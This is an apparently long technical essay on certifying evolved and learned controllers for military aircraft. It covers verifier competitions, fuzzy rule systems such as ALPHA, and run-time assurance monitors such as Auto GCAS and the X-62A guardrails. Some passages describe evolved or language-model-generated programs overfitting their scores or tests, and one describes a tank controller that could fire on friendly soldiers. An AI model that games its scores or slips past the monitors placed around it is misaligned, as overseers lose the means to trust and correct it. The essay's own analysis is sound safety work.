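A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. The winner had no trouble with the largest network but failed on much smaller transformers more than a third of the time. The problems for the large network concerned small changes to the pixels of particular photographs, whereas an ACAS Xu property covers a wide range of encounters. A proof about a 138-million-parameter network may therefore cover very little of what the network does.

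The 94 percent is also not an estimate of how often a proof would succeed in practice, because the competing teams vote on which benchmarks enter the main track. However, some designers made their benchmarks harder by removing the easy cases.

Verifiers make mistakes. Eight of the 13 lost points for at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. One of them, Agate, had 955 of these, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Even the winner made one error, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

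False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples. The competition's organisers accept a reported proof unless another program produces a valid counterexample, and the designers of the transformer benchmark had already removed the cases where they could find one. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in that benchmark, 77 more than the winner, but lost points for ten results on other benchmarks. Its perfect score may reflect a real advance or a fault, and the competition's rules provide no way to tell.

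The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. An auditor who relies on any of these programs has to trust complicated software. Ladner and colleagues say that, as a long-term goal, verifiers should output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

### Rounding on a real computer

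Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards leaves 0, while subtracting it first leaves 1. A graphics processor and a flight computer may add the same numbers in different orders, and so get slightly different outputs from the same network. The difference is usually tiny, but when two scores are almost equal, it can change a left turn into a right turn.

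Rounding affects the verifiers too. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They monitored the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but say that this does not guarantee a correct result.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the specification's constraints only within a small tolerance, so one program could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. For 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample on a fixed version of the software and required its input to lie exactly within the permitted range. If its output broke the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the program that found it kept its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that borderline cases may still come out differently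 on another computer.

This weakness of the tools is documented but not known to have caused accidents, and engineers can allow for it. They could prove that the elevator command never exceeds 9.9 degrees and show separately that rounding cannot add another 0.1. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Either way, the certification file should state which computer and software version the proof assumes, because a later upgrade could change the arithmetic.

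### Requirements that have no formula

A computer can evaluate "no more than 10 degrees" or "at least 500 feet apart", but not "fire only at combatants", because nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the images that show a combatant. An image may not even show whether a person is a lawful target. A soldier who has surrendered no longer is one, and a civilian may carry a rifle.

For image recognition, researchers usually prove local robustness. They take one image and show that no change to its pixels within a stated limit will alter the network's label. The proof rules out some attacks, but it doesn't show that the label is correct. If the network has labelled a farmer as a combatant, the proof guarantees that it will give the same wrong label to every picture within that limit.

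Even this limited guarantee is hard to obtain. Ladner and colleagues describe a network, trained to make such proofs possible, that sorts small photographs into ten categories. It labelled 84 percent of the test images correctly. For 66 percent, a verifier could also prove that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 of its brightness range would not alter the label. For a similar network and a limit of 8/255, the figures fell to 57 and 35 percent. Shadows, smoke or camouflage can change a picture far more than either limit.

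One way around the problem is to include a model of the camera in the proof. In the taxiing benchmark, a second network generates the runway images that the controller receives, using the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Engineers can then state a requirement in terms of position and heading instead of pixels. The proof covers only images that the second network can generate, so it may not cover a real runway with an unfamiliar shadow. For combatants, there is no similarly short list of measurements from which to generate images.

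### What a proof earns under DO-333

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, lets an applicant use proofs in place of some tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. DO-333 still requires some tests on the actual computer, which help catch differences between the model and the machine.

A sound proof that the elevator controller stays within the 10-degree limit would be much stronger evidence than a sample of test flights. A proof about the four hand-written lines of code between the network and the elevator would be easier and would serve the same purpose. Neither proof would provide traceability inside the network.

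Proofs also cover only what somebody thought to specify. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, supplied the competition with networks that estimate how much working life a mechanical component has left. Some specifications require the estimate to stay stable when sensor readings change slightly, and others require it to move in the right direction as the readings shift. Seven verifiers solved all 62 problems. Each check excludes only one kind of unintended behaviour, though the company presents such checks as an important step towards showing that a network has no unintended functions. A network could contain the equivalent of the forgotten hangar line, and the engineers might not know about it even if every proof in its file were correct.

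## Limiting the search to designs people can read

Before the search starts, an engineer can limit an evolutionary algorithm to designs in a readable form, such as if-then rules or program code, instead of letting it set thousands of unlabelled weights. These designs are easier to trace, repair and prove things about, but reading one is not always enough to predict what it will do.

### A fuzzy rule in numbers

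The best-documented military work of this kind uses fuzzy rules. An ordinary if-then rule either applies or doesn't, while a fuzzy rule applies to a degree between 0 and 1. Suppose the designer of the elevator controller from the earlier examples defines "slow" as 200 knots and "fast" as 300 knots. A speed of 260 knots then counts as 0.6 fast and 0.4 slow. A stick pulled 80 percent of the way back counts as 0.8 "fully back" and 0.2 "centred". A membership function is the curve that converts a reading into such a degree.

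With two words for each input, the controller needs four rules. It multiplies the degrees to get each rule's weight, then takes the weighted average of the commands:

*y* = Σ *μᵢμⱼUᵢⱼ* / Σ *μᵢμⱼ*

Here *μᵢ* and *μⱼ* are the degrees for the two inputs, and *Uᵢⱼ* is the rule's command. *Fuzzy Logic Controller Stability Analysis Using a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Approach*, by Arnett, Cook and colleagues, uses this formula. Other fuzzy systems combine their rules a little differently.

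| If the speed is | and the stick is | Weight | Command | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | fully back | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 25° | 8.0° |
| fast | fully back | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 10° | 4.8° |
| slow | centred | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0° | 0° |
| fast | centred | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0° | 0° |

The weights add up to 1 and the command is 12.8 degrees, which breaks the requirement of at most 10 degrees above 250 knots. An engineer who read the four rules would probably still approve them, because the rule for fast flight gives 10 degrees. But 260 knots still counts as partly slow, so that rule alone doesn't determine the command. Just above 250 knots, with the stick fully back, the command is almost 17.5 degrees.

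Moving the peak of "fast" to 250 knots fixes the problem. Above that speed, only the two "fast" rules then have any weight, and a weighted average of their outputs, 10 and 0, can't exceed 10. This proves that the limit holds for every speed above 250 knots and every stick position, and the proof is short because people can read the rules.

An evolutionary algorithm can set both the commands and the peaks. *Genetic Fuzzy Trees and their Application Towards Autonomous Training and Control* (Ernest, Cohen and Kivelevitch, 2015) describes an encoding that lists every rule's output in a fixed order, so the rules above would become the string 25, 10, 0, 0. The paper's algorithm adjusts the membership functions at the same time.

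### Splitting one decision into several

A complete rule set needs a rule for every combination of words. With five words per input, two inputs need 25 rules, four need 625 and ten need almost 10 million. In *Complexity reduction in fuzzy inference systems*, Weinschenk calls this growth "rule explosion" and says it prevents most fuzzy systems from scaling up.

Ernest, Cohen and Kivelevitch introduced the genetic fuzzy tree, which avoids most of the growth in the number of rules by dividing the decision among small rule sets. Some sets take sensor readings, and others take the outputs of earlier sets. Their first example controlled a squadron of simulated combat drones that had to get past missile sites using a limited stock of defensive missiles and a laser that recharged slowly.

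*Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* (Ernest, Arnett and Phillips, 2023) describes a controller for a small battle in the video game StarCraft II. The controller has ten inputs in all and is divided into six rule sets with two inputs each, for a total of 150 rules. A single rule set with all ten inputs and the same four outputs would need 4 × 5¹⁰, or 39,062,500, rules. At one rule per second, a person could read the 150 rules in two and a half minutes, but would need about 450 days to read the single large set.

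The designers had to decide which inputs to group together. For a tank, one rule set rates how effective a shot would be, a second rates how safe it is for friendly soldiers nearby, and a third combines the two ratings into a score for how strongly to favour firing. Unrestricted evolution doesn't assign a purpose to each part in this way, and these choices give an auditor a partial record of the design. They also limit what the controller can take into account. The third set receives a single number for safety, so it can't distinguish a light hit on a badly wounded soldier from a heavy hit on a healthy one if both get the same rating.

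### ALPHA

The best-known genetic fuzzy tree is ALPHA, which Psibernetix, a small Ohio company, began developing with the US Air Force Research Laboratory in May 2015. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes a mission in which ALPHA flies four simulated fighters against two that have longer-range missiles and the support of a radar aircraft. ALPHA takes in more than 150 inputs, including positions, speeds, estimated missile ranges and the number of shots the enemy has fired. Even with two words for each of 150 inputs, a single rule set would need 2¹⁵⁰ rules, a 46-digit number.

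ALPHA has separate branches for tactics, firing, evasion, situational awareness and "defensiveness", a measure from 0 to 100 percent of how threatened each aircraft is. The defensiveness branch combines distance and altitude into an effective range, then combines that range with the threat's direction and rate of turn. Other branches use the result to plan evasive manoeuvres and time defensive shots. The fitness function continually subtracted the aircraft's defensiveness from the score, so the search favoured candidates that won without coming close to defeat.

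Most of the 2016 evidence of ALPHA's skill comes from one person. Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel and former instructor in adversary tactics, flew the two opposing aircraft. He easily beat the laboratory's previous program, but in repeated attempts against ALPHA he lost every time and never shot down an aircraft. Lee was not independent, unlike the test pilots who judged the X-31's evolved manoeuvres. He had helped Psibernetix develop ALPHA's tactics, and he is one of the paper's six authors. Ernest and Cohen call their findings preliminary and promise formal results later.

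Nicholas Ernest, who was chief executive of Psibernetix, later told a conference that 12 fighter pilots had flown with and against ALPHA. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that ALPHA won numerous fights, both four against two and two against two, although its aircraft were 200 knots slower and could make only gentle turns. "This is not reality," Ernest said. The magazine did not give totals for the fights.

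According to the paper's abstract, one strength of such systems is that formal methods can verify that they follow safety specifications and operating doctrines. The paper explains that a program could translate the fuzzy rules into logic, and a solver could then check a requirement for all starting conditions at once. But it doesn't state any requirements for ALPHA or report a proof or counterexample. It therefore demonstrates strong performance in a simulator and plausibly argues that part of ALPHA is verifiable. The argument covers only the fuzzy rules, but the search also adjusted thresholds and formations, and ALPHA changes its firing range during a mission if the enemy keeps evading its missiles. A proof about the whole program would have to include these parts too.

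### Four requirements in a video game

Members of the same group did publish verification results for other controllers. *Formal Verification of a Genetic Fuzzy System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Navigation* (Arnett, Ernest and colleagues, 2020) is about a drone that flies along a virtual corridor and visits targets. Research Outreach's *Improving the safety of unmanned aerial systems* (2022), a feature that the team approved, lists four requirements, including that the drone must turn away if a side sensor detects a wall less than 50 metres away. The evolved controller broke several of them, and the feature describes the repairs as future work.

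The StarCraft study went further because its authors also repaired the controller. In its main battle, six marines, one siege tank and one medical aircraft face 16 zerglings, which are fast creatures that attack at close range. When the game's own programs control both sides, the human ground forces lose with at least seven zerglings still alive on average. The score was

25 × (marines alive) + (friendly health left) − (enemy health left) − (time steps / 100)

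The search ran for 50 generations of 60 candidates each. Because luck affected the results, each candidate fought three battles and was scored on its worst, for a total of 9,000 battles. In the worst of the best candidate's three battles, four marines survived and all the zerglings died, for a score of 100 + 292 − 0 − 2.51 = 389.49.

Ernest, Arnett and Phillips then wrote four requirements and checked them with jKind, a formal verification program. The inputs and outputs in the requirements range from 0 to 1. A "bid" is how strongly the rules favour a target or a patient, and the tank fires only if its highest bid is above 0.5.

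| Requirement in words | In numbers | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Don't favour healing a healthy marine who is not under attack | If health > 0.75 and damage rate = 0, healing bid < 0.25 | Broken, with a bid of 0.3 |
| Don't waste shots on a nearly dead target that another marine is already attacking | If target health < 0.15 and marines assigned > 0, firing bid < 0.25 | Proved |
| Don't hit a weakened friendly soldier unless the shot is very effective | If friendly damage > 0, lowest friendly health is between 0.15 and 0.40 and effectiveness < 0.75, tank's bid < 0.5 | Broken, with a bid of 0.55 |
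| Never hit a friendly soldier | If friendly damage > 0, tank's bid < 0.5 | Broken by the same case |

The score hadn't included any of these requirements. It penalized the loss of a marine regardless of who had killed him, so a tank could shell its own side whenever that won the battle with lower losses.

The first counterexample involved a marine at full health (1.0) with a damage rate of 0. Only one rule applied fully at that point, and it set the healing bid to "low" when health was very high and damage was none. The team fixed the violation by changing "low" to "very low", a one-word edit that would not have been possible for a similar fault in a neural network. In a small battle built to show the effect, the medical aircraft had first healed a slightly wounded marine while a more seriously wounded one died. After the change, both survived.

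The third requirement involved three connected rule sets, and changing any one of them could probably have fixed the problem. The team lowered the outputs of the set that rates safety, because this kept the set's meaning closest to its name.

To meet the fourth requirement, the researchers adjusted the tank's rules by hand until jKind proved that it would never choose to fire when the shot would hurt a friendly soldier. In a test battle with one tank, two marines and six zerglings, the zerglings crowded around a marine and the tank held its fire. Both marines died, and because the tank can't hit targets close to it, the mission failed. The proof was correct and the controller met the requirement, but a requirement meant to protect the marines had stopped the tank from defending them. Catching this kind of mistake is a task for validation, not verification. A commander might still want the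 strict rule, but should know about this risk before approving it.

The study doesn't give the repaired controllers' scores in the original battle. Its proofs cover the controllers' rules but not how units move or how much damage they take in the game, so they can't show that any marine will survive. They also assume that the controller's estimate of friendly damage is right. In the game, a program can look up every soldier's position, but a real tank would depend on sensors that could miss somebody. All three authors worked for Thales Avionics, which sells the software they used. Neither that software nor the finished controller is openly available, so an outsider can check the paper's reasoning but can't rerun the proof.

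### Stability

The StarCraft requirements concern one decision at a time. A flight controller must also be stable, meaning that a small disturbance dies away instead of growing. Reading the rules won't show whether the controller is stable, because stability depends on how the controller and the aircraft affect each other over time.

Arnett and colleagues tried to prove stability for a fuzzy controller that balances an upright pendulum. It has seven words for the pendulum's angle and seven for its speed, which gives 49 rules. They restricted the membership functions to triangles, each reaching zero where its neighbours peak. This divides the possible inputs into 36 regions, and within each one the controller is a short formula:

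*T* = *K*₁*e* + *K*₂*r* + *K*₁₂*er* + *K*c

where *T* is the torque, *e* the error in the angle, *r* the rate at which that error is changing, and the *K*s are constants for that region. A solver can work with such formulas directly.

The first requirement was that the torque push the pendulum back whenever it is off centre and moving further away. The solver proved this for all 36 regions. To check their method, the researchers deliberately put in a wrong rule, and the solver found the region with the fault.

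To check stability itself, they looked for a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that is zero only when the pendulum is upright and at rest. If the controller never lets this quantity increase, the pendulum can't swing further and further away. They chose ½*ω*² + 243(1 − cos *θ*), where *θ* is the angle and *ω* the speed of rotation. It didn't increase at any of the points they tried in simulation, but the solver found increases in eight of the 36 regions.

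This result is inconclusive, because a different function might prove the controller stable. In 5,000 further simulations that started in the eight regions, the pendulum behaved well enough for the researchers to think the controller is probably stable. A conventional linear controller, whose whole behaviour fits in one short formula, failed the same kind of mathematical test. So the obstacle was the choice of function, and readable rules do little to help with that. An evolved flight controller would be even harder to prove stable, since the model would have to describe an aircraft instead of a pendulum.

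### Behaviour trees

Other researchers evolve behaviour trees, which are diagrams that set out which conditions a robot checks, in what order, and what it does in each case. For example, a robot might turn if something is in front of it and otherwise head for the light. According to *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020), one group used automatically generated trees to control a swarm of 20 small wheeled robots. The hardware limited the trees to six actions and six conditions. Researchers also evolved trees for a foraging swarm of Kilobots, another kind of small robot, and chose trees because a human observer can follow them.

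*Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) describes a behaviour tree that was evolved in simulation and then moved to the DelFly Explorer, a 20-gram flapping-wing drone. The real drone differed from the simulated one, as usually happens, but because the tree was readable, the designer could see which parts of the behaviour the difference affected and adapt them. By contrast, Thompson's evolved circuit did worse in another corner of its chip, and the only remedy was to evolve it further.

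Investigators may even be able to recover a tree by watching the robots. *Understandable Controller Extraction from Video Observations of Swarms* (2022) describes an evolutionary algorithm that searches for a tree whose swarm moves like the recorded one. It recovered 75 of 100 trees exactly. The method could help investigators audit a swarm whose software is missing, though an enemy with clear footage could also use it. The recordings came from simulated swarms running simple trees, and the paper leaves actions such as communication and transport to later work.

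Each robot in a swarm may follow a few simple rules that people can read in its tree, but what the swarm does depends on how dozens of robots affect one another, which the tree doesn't describe.

### Programs written by language models

The newest readable form is ordinary program code. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps a population of programs and uses a large language model to suggest changes to them. It runs and scores the new programs, then uses the best ones as the basis for further changes, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains. A classical evolutionary algorithm changes symbols at random, and most random changes to a program would break it. The language model has learned from human code, so its changes are more likely to work. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that scoring is just as necessary,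 because language models can write plausible programs that fail when they run.

Several groups have applied the idea to controllers. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), Guo, Li and colleagues evolve control programs that they say people can inspect, modify and formally verify. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) describes programs that come with plain-language explanations. Readable controllers are older than language models. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) lists earlier methods, including one from 2018 that extracts a verifiable decision tree from a trained controller.

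Such code looks much closer to what a certification authority could accept. If the evolved elevator controller contained the line `if airspeed > 250: limit = 10`, an engineer could trace it to the requirement and test it. But she still couldn't assume each line was there for a reason.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on mathematical and programming problems. The most common kind of change was adjusting numerical settings. In the mathematical runs, the best program was typically a third longer than the first and contained 70 percent more numbers. An engineer can read a line such as `if range < 7.31: turn` but can't tell from it why the threshold is 7.31 and not 8. About 30 percent of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run,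 so a program's history is a poor guide to why it has its final form.

The code can also fit its tests too closely. Pelleriti and colleagues took the best programs from 30 combinations of system and programming problem and rescored them on hidden tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 percent of their problems. On one problem, a system's public score rose while its result on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 rating points.

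Explanations in plain language need checking too. The search keeps programs because they score well, and a wrong comment doesn't lower a program's score. But these systems can leave much better records than older ones. Pelleriti and colleagues saved every program with its parents, its score and the text the language model received. The more recent *AgenticEvolve* (2026) published its run records and audits of access to the evaluation.

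### Whether readability costs performance

Limiting the search to readable designs can exclude the best one, so it may reduce performance. Ernest, Arnett and Phillips tested this by evolving two less readable controllers for the same StarCraft battle, again with 60 candidates and 50 generations.

| Controller | Rules | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Six small rule sets | 150 | 389.49 |
| The tank's three sets merged into one | 700 | Behind for most of the run, slightly higher at the end |
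| Everything in one set | 4,194,304 | Much lower |

The last controller, with 4 million rules, had four words per input instead of five, because the five-word version had 39 million rules and didn't fit in the computer's 32 gigabytes of memory. A larger rule set can in principle do everything a smaller one can and more, at least if it has as many words per input, but the search has to find good values for all the rules, and 50 generations were far too few for 4 million. The readable controller therefore did much better than the largest one. It did slightly worse than the middle one, but with a single run of each, that difference could be luck.

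This comparison covers only fuzzy systems. The paper doesn't test its controller against a neural network and says that it doesn't aim to show better performance. Ernest and Cohen compared ALPHA only with an older program and with people. Showing that a readable combat controller performs as well as a neural network would require a contest between the two, with the same aircraft, the same training time and opponents that neither had faced before.

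Designers can also make readability part of the goal. In *Compact and Transparent Fuzzy Models and Classifiers*, Roubos and Setnes (2001) repeatedly simplified their rules during a genetic search, then ran a final round that aimed for both accuracy and transparency. They report a compact, highly accurate set of rules, but their problems were much smaller than air combat.

### Whether large rule sets stay readable

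Ernest, Arnett and Phillips point out that a system using fuzzy logic is explainable only if somebody designs it to be. They suggest explaining a decision by naming the word that best fits each input. For the elevator controller at 260 knots, this would give "the command is 10 degrees because the speed is fast and the stick is fully back". The actual command was 12.8 degrees, and the rule in the explanation had less than half the weight. If one rule set had ten inputs, each fitting its best word to a degree of 0.6, the rule in the explanation would have a weight of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Small rule sets make such explanations more accurate, but an explanation of a tree has to cover several sets and can lose accuracy at each.

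The names can also mislead. Designers choose a name such as "shot safety" before the search, but the score depends only on what the tank does. The search could evolve a first rule set that gives dangerous shots a high safety rating and a last set that holds fire when the rating is high. The tank would behave correctly, but anyone who read either set alone would misunderstand it. To catch this, a reviewer has to check that each intermediate value matches its name.

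Some rules may never have mattered during the search. *Optimization with behavioral evaluation and rule base coverage*, a patent from February 2023, proposes guiding the search by both how many of its rules each candidate has used in testing and how well it meets its formal specifications. This would leave fewer untested rules from early generations.

The repairs in the StarCraft study are good evidence that people can work with 150 evolved rules, although the people who made the repairs had designed the tree and knew the game well. ALPHA is much larger, and Ernest and Cohen don't say how many rules it has. Neither paper reports a test of whether pilots or engineers from outside the team could predict the controller's next action by reading the rules.

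## Putting a verified monitor around an opaque controller

Engineers can keep an aircraft out of some kinds of danger without explaining its controller, provided that a simpler system can take over in time. This approach, called run-time assurance, combines the unverified controller with a verified fallback, a monitor that checks for danger, and a rule for switching between the controller and the fallback. Engineers write the three parts other than the controller by ordinary methods, so they can trace those parts to requirements and test them or prove them correct.

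The four hand-written lines between the neural network and the elevator are a very simple monitor that only has to check the command itself. Keeping an aircraft from hitting the ground is harder, because a command that is harmless at 2,000 metres may be fatal at 200.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the monitor does not depend on the controller's inner workings, so developers can change the controller, or evolve a new one, without verifying the monitor again. In the 1990s, Thompson and Layzell proposed a similar arrangement for evolved circuits, surrounding them with simpler, verified error recovery.

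### When the monitor has to act

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish allowed states from safe ones. A state is safe only if the fallback can keep the vehicle within the allowed states from then on. Their example is a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which is in an allowed state because it has not hit anything, but is not safe because it can no longer brake in time.

Let φ(*t*, *x*) be the state an aircraft reaches *t* seconds after state *x* if the fallback is flying it. Let *A* be the set of allowed states, such as all those above the ground, and let *B* be a smaller set within *A* that the fallback can hold indefinitely, such as level flight over a flat plain. The safe set *S* contains every state *x* for which

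φ(*t*, *x*) is in *A* for all *t* from 0 to *T*, and φ(*T*, *x*) is in *B*

where *T* is the time allowed for the recovery. The switching rule in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) then takes one line:

command = the controller's command if it leads to a state in *S* at the next check; otherwise, the fallback's command

If the aircraft starts in *S*, it stays there, because the rule passes on the controller's command only when the next state is also in *S*, and the fallback can complete its recovery from any state in *S*. This argument holds for any controller, whether a neural network, an evolved rule set or a random number generator, provided the model of the aircraft is right.

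Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second over flat ground. The fallback pulls up with an upward acceleration of 30 m/s², but takes half a second to start. For a descent rate *v*, delay *d* and acceleration *a*, the height lost before the aircraft levels off is

*vd* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 100 × 0.5 + 100²/(2 × 30) = 50 + 167 = 217 metres

The monitor must therefore act before the aircraft falls below 217 metres. If it waited until 200 metres, the aircraft would reach the ground still descending at 32 metres per second. The monitor must also allow for the time between checks. If it checks ten times a second, the aircraft falls 10 metres between checks, so the monitor must act whenever a check finds the aircraft below 227 metres.

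### What errors do to the margin

The calculation so far assumes perfect sensors and an aircraft that behaves exactly like the model. The next table shows the height reading at which the monitor must act if either assumption is slightly wrong. It leaves out the time between checks.

| Error | Height reading needed |
|---|---|
| None | 217 m |
| The altimeter reads 10 m too high | 227 m |
| The true descent rate is 105 m/s, but the sensor shows 100 | 236 m |
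| The pull-up reaches only 27 m/s² | 235 m |
| The delay is 0.6 seconds | 227 m |
| All four together | 277 m |

The monitor needs a margin of about 60 metres to cover all four errors. The 5 percent error in descent rate requires more height than the altimeter error because stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

A fixed margin of 60 metres would interrupt a drone flying level at 50 metres, where it may be in no danger. A monitor that recalculates the margin at each check needs only about 14 metres in level flight to allow for the same errors. In either case, engineers must know how large the errors can get. If the altimeter sticks at 1,000 metres, no reasonable margin will help, so the system also needs a way to detect failed sensors.

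### Simplex and the ASTM standard

In the classic arrangement, Simplex, the monitor transfers control completely from the controller to the fallback. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The aircraft's main controller is complex and highly optimised, while a secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps it within the limits of that simpler design.

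Engineers also have to decide when the monitor should hand control back to the opaque controller. If it does so as soon as the danger has passed, the controller may dive again at once, and the aircraft will keep returning to the edge of the safe set. Engineers can instead keep the fallback in control until a stated condition holds, such as the aircraft being on a course clear of the ground.

Even the fallback can be partly opaque. Hobbs and colleagues describe a version in which an unverified program proposes escape routes and the monitor simulates each one before accepting it. If the program fails to find a new safe route, the aircraft flies the last one the monitor accepted. An evolved escape manoeuvre could therefore serve as a fallback, provided the simulation was accurate.

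ASTM International, a standards organisation, based the first version of F3269, its standard for run-time assurance on unmanned aircraft, on the Simplex arrangement. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the standard offers a way to certify controllers that cannot meet existing standards by placing most of the verification burden on the monitor, fallback and switching logic. The second version also allows designs that adjust commands instead of switching. Aviation regulators have also called for architectural safeguards around learned components.

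F3269 discusses aircraft with several fallbacks, such as one to avoid the ground, one to avoid other aircraft and one to stay out of a no-fly zone. These can conflict. If a drone is about to both hit a hillside and enter a no-fly zone, the switching logic may deal with the hillside first and let the drone enter the zone. An integrated fallback could look for a turn that avoids both, but it would cost more and take longer to develop.

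A monitor does not replace all other safety work. Under MIL-STD-882E, adding one would change the elevator controller's classification from "autonomous" to "semi-autonomous", but its criticality index would stay at 1, so the developers would still have to analyse its code.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best evidence for run-time assurance comes from aircraft with human pilots. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014. The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If that path would enter a safety buffer above the terrain, the system rolls the wings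 level and pulls up at 5 g.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* claims 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, but the counts may differ only because the pages were last updated at different times. The system moved to the F-35 in 2019.

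In the requirements for Auto GCAS, preventing collisions came third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not activate during aerial refuelling, during landing or when a subsystem it relies on has failed, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off, which would leave them with no protection.

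To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, they decided that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could succeed. In the example above, a margin of 60 metres at 100 metres per second is 0.6 seconds, so pilots would probably accept the recovery.

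These real recoveries are stronger evidence than any simulation, but human pilots rarely need saving. The laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of the F-16 deaths caused by flight into terrain. Suppose a monitor succeeds 98 percent of the time and an opaque controller needs rescuing once every 100 flight hours. The aircraft would crash about once every 5,000 hours, which is far too often for most uses. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the controller itself.

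### Learned agents on the X-62A

The most prominent flights of learned controllers took place under Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In early December 2022, its developers loaded their software into the X-62A VISTA at Edwards Air Force Base in California and flew it several times over several days. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says that less than three years earlier, such software was flying only simulated F-16s.

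The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). Over those flights, it changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). Ordinary certification would require the team to trace and test such changes before each flight. The X-62A has what the Air Force Research Laboratory calls a safety trip system, and an official there said that its design lets the team update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours.

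In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the agent at any time, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. The Air Force and DARPA did not disclose who won, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*.

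This shows that a team can fly learned agents in close combat manoeuvres without an accident, given a safety pilot and a trip system. It is weak evidence about the agents' own reliability. Even if all 21 flights had been free of dangerous behaviour, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate would be 13 percent per flight, and that bound would apply only if the software had stayed the same throughout. Kohler also doesn't report how often the trip system automatically disengaged an agent, which would be better evidence about the agents than the unused switch.

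The Air Force allowed the agents to fly as part of an experiment. There is no public record of anyone approving them for operational service or for flight without a safety pilot. When Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A on 3 May 2024, neither he nor the safety pilot behind him touched the controls. FlightGlobal reported that a safety pilot had been aboard for every autonomous flight of the aircraft.

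The conditions for such tests can be narrow. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes a planned test of a neural network that flies in formation behind another aircraft. A human pilot would fly to and from the test range, a run-time monitor would prevent collisions, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over. The team would plan and simulate every flight beforehand and fly only in daylight, with no adversary.

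The ACE flights also left out much of what makes combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* notes that the X-62A did not integrate real-world sensors, face contested environments or uncooperative adversaries, or fly any missions beyond air-to-air combat.

### A pilot who tried to break the limits

In September 2024 another team used the X-62A to test a monitor instead of a learned controller. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe five flights in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Their system blends the two commands instead of switching between them:

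command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, where λ = e^(−β*h*)

Here *h* is roughly the smallest clearance from any limit along the predicted path of the fallback, a level 180-degree turn. The constant β sets how early the system intervenes. If β is 0.01 per metre, the fallback contributes 5 percent of the command when *h* is 300 metres, 61 percent at 50 metres and 100 percent at zero. The system handled g-force separately, by capping the command much as the four hand-written lines cap the elevator.

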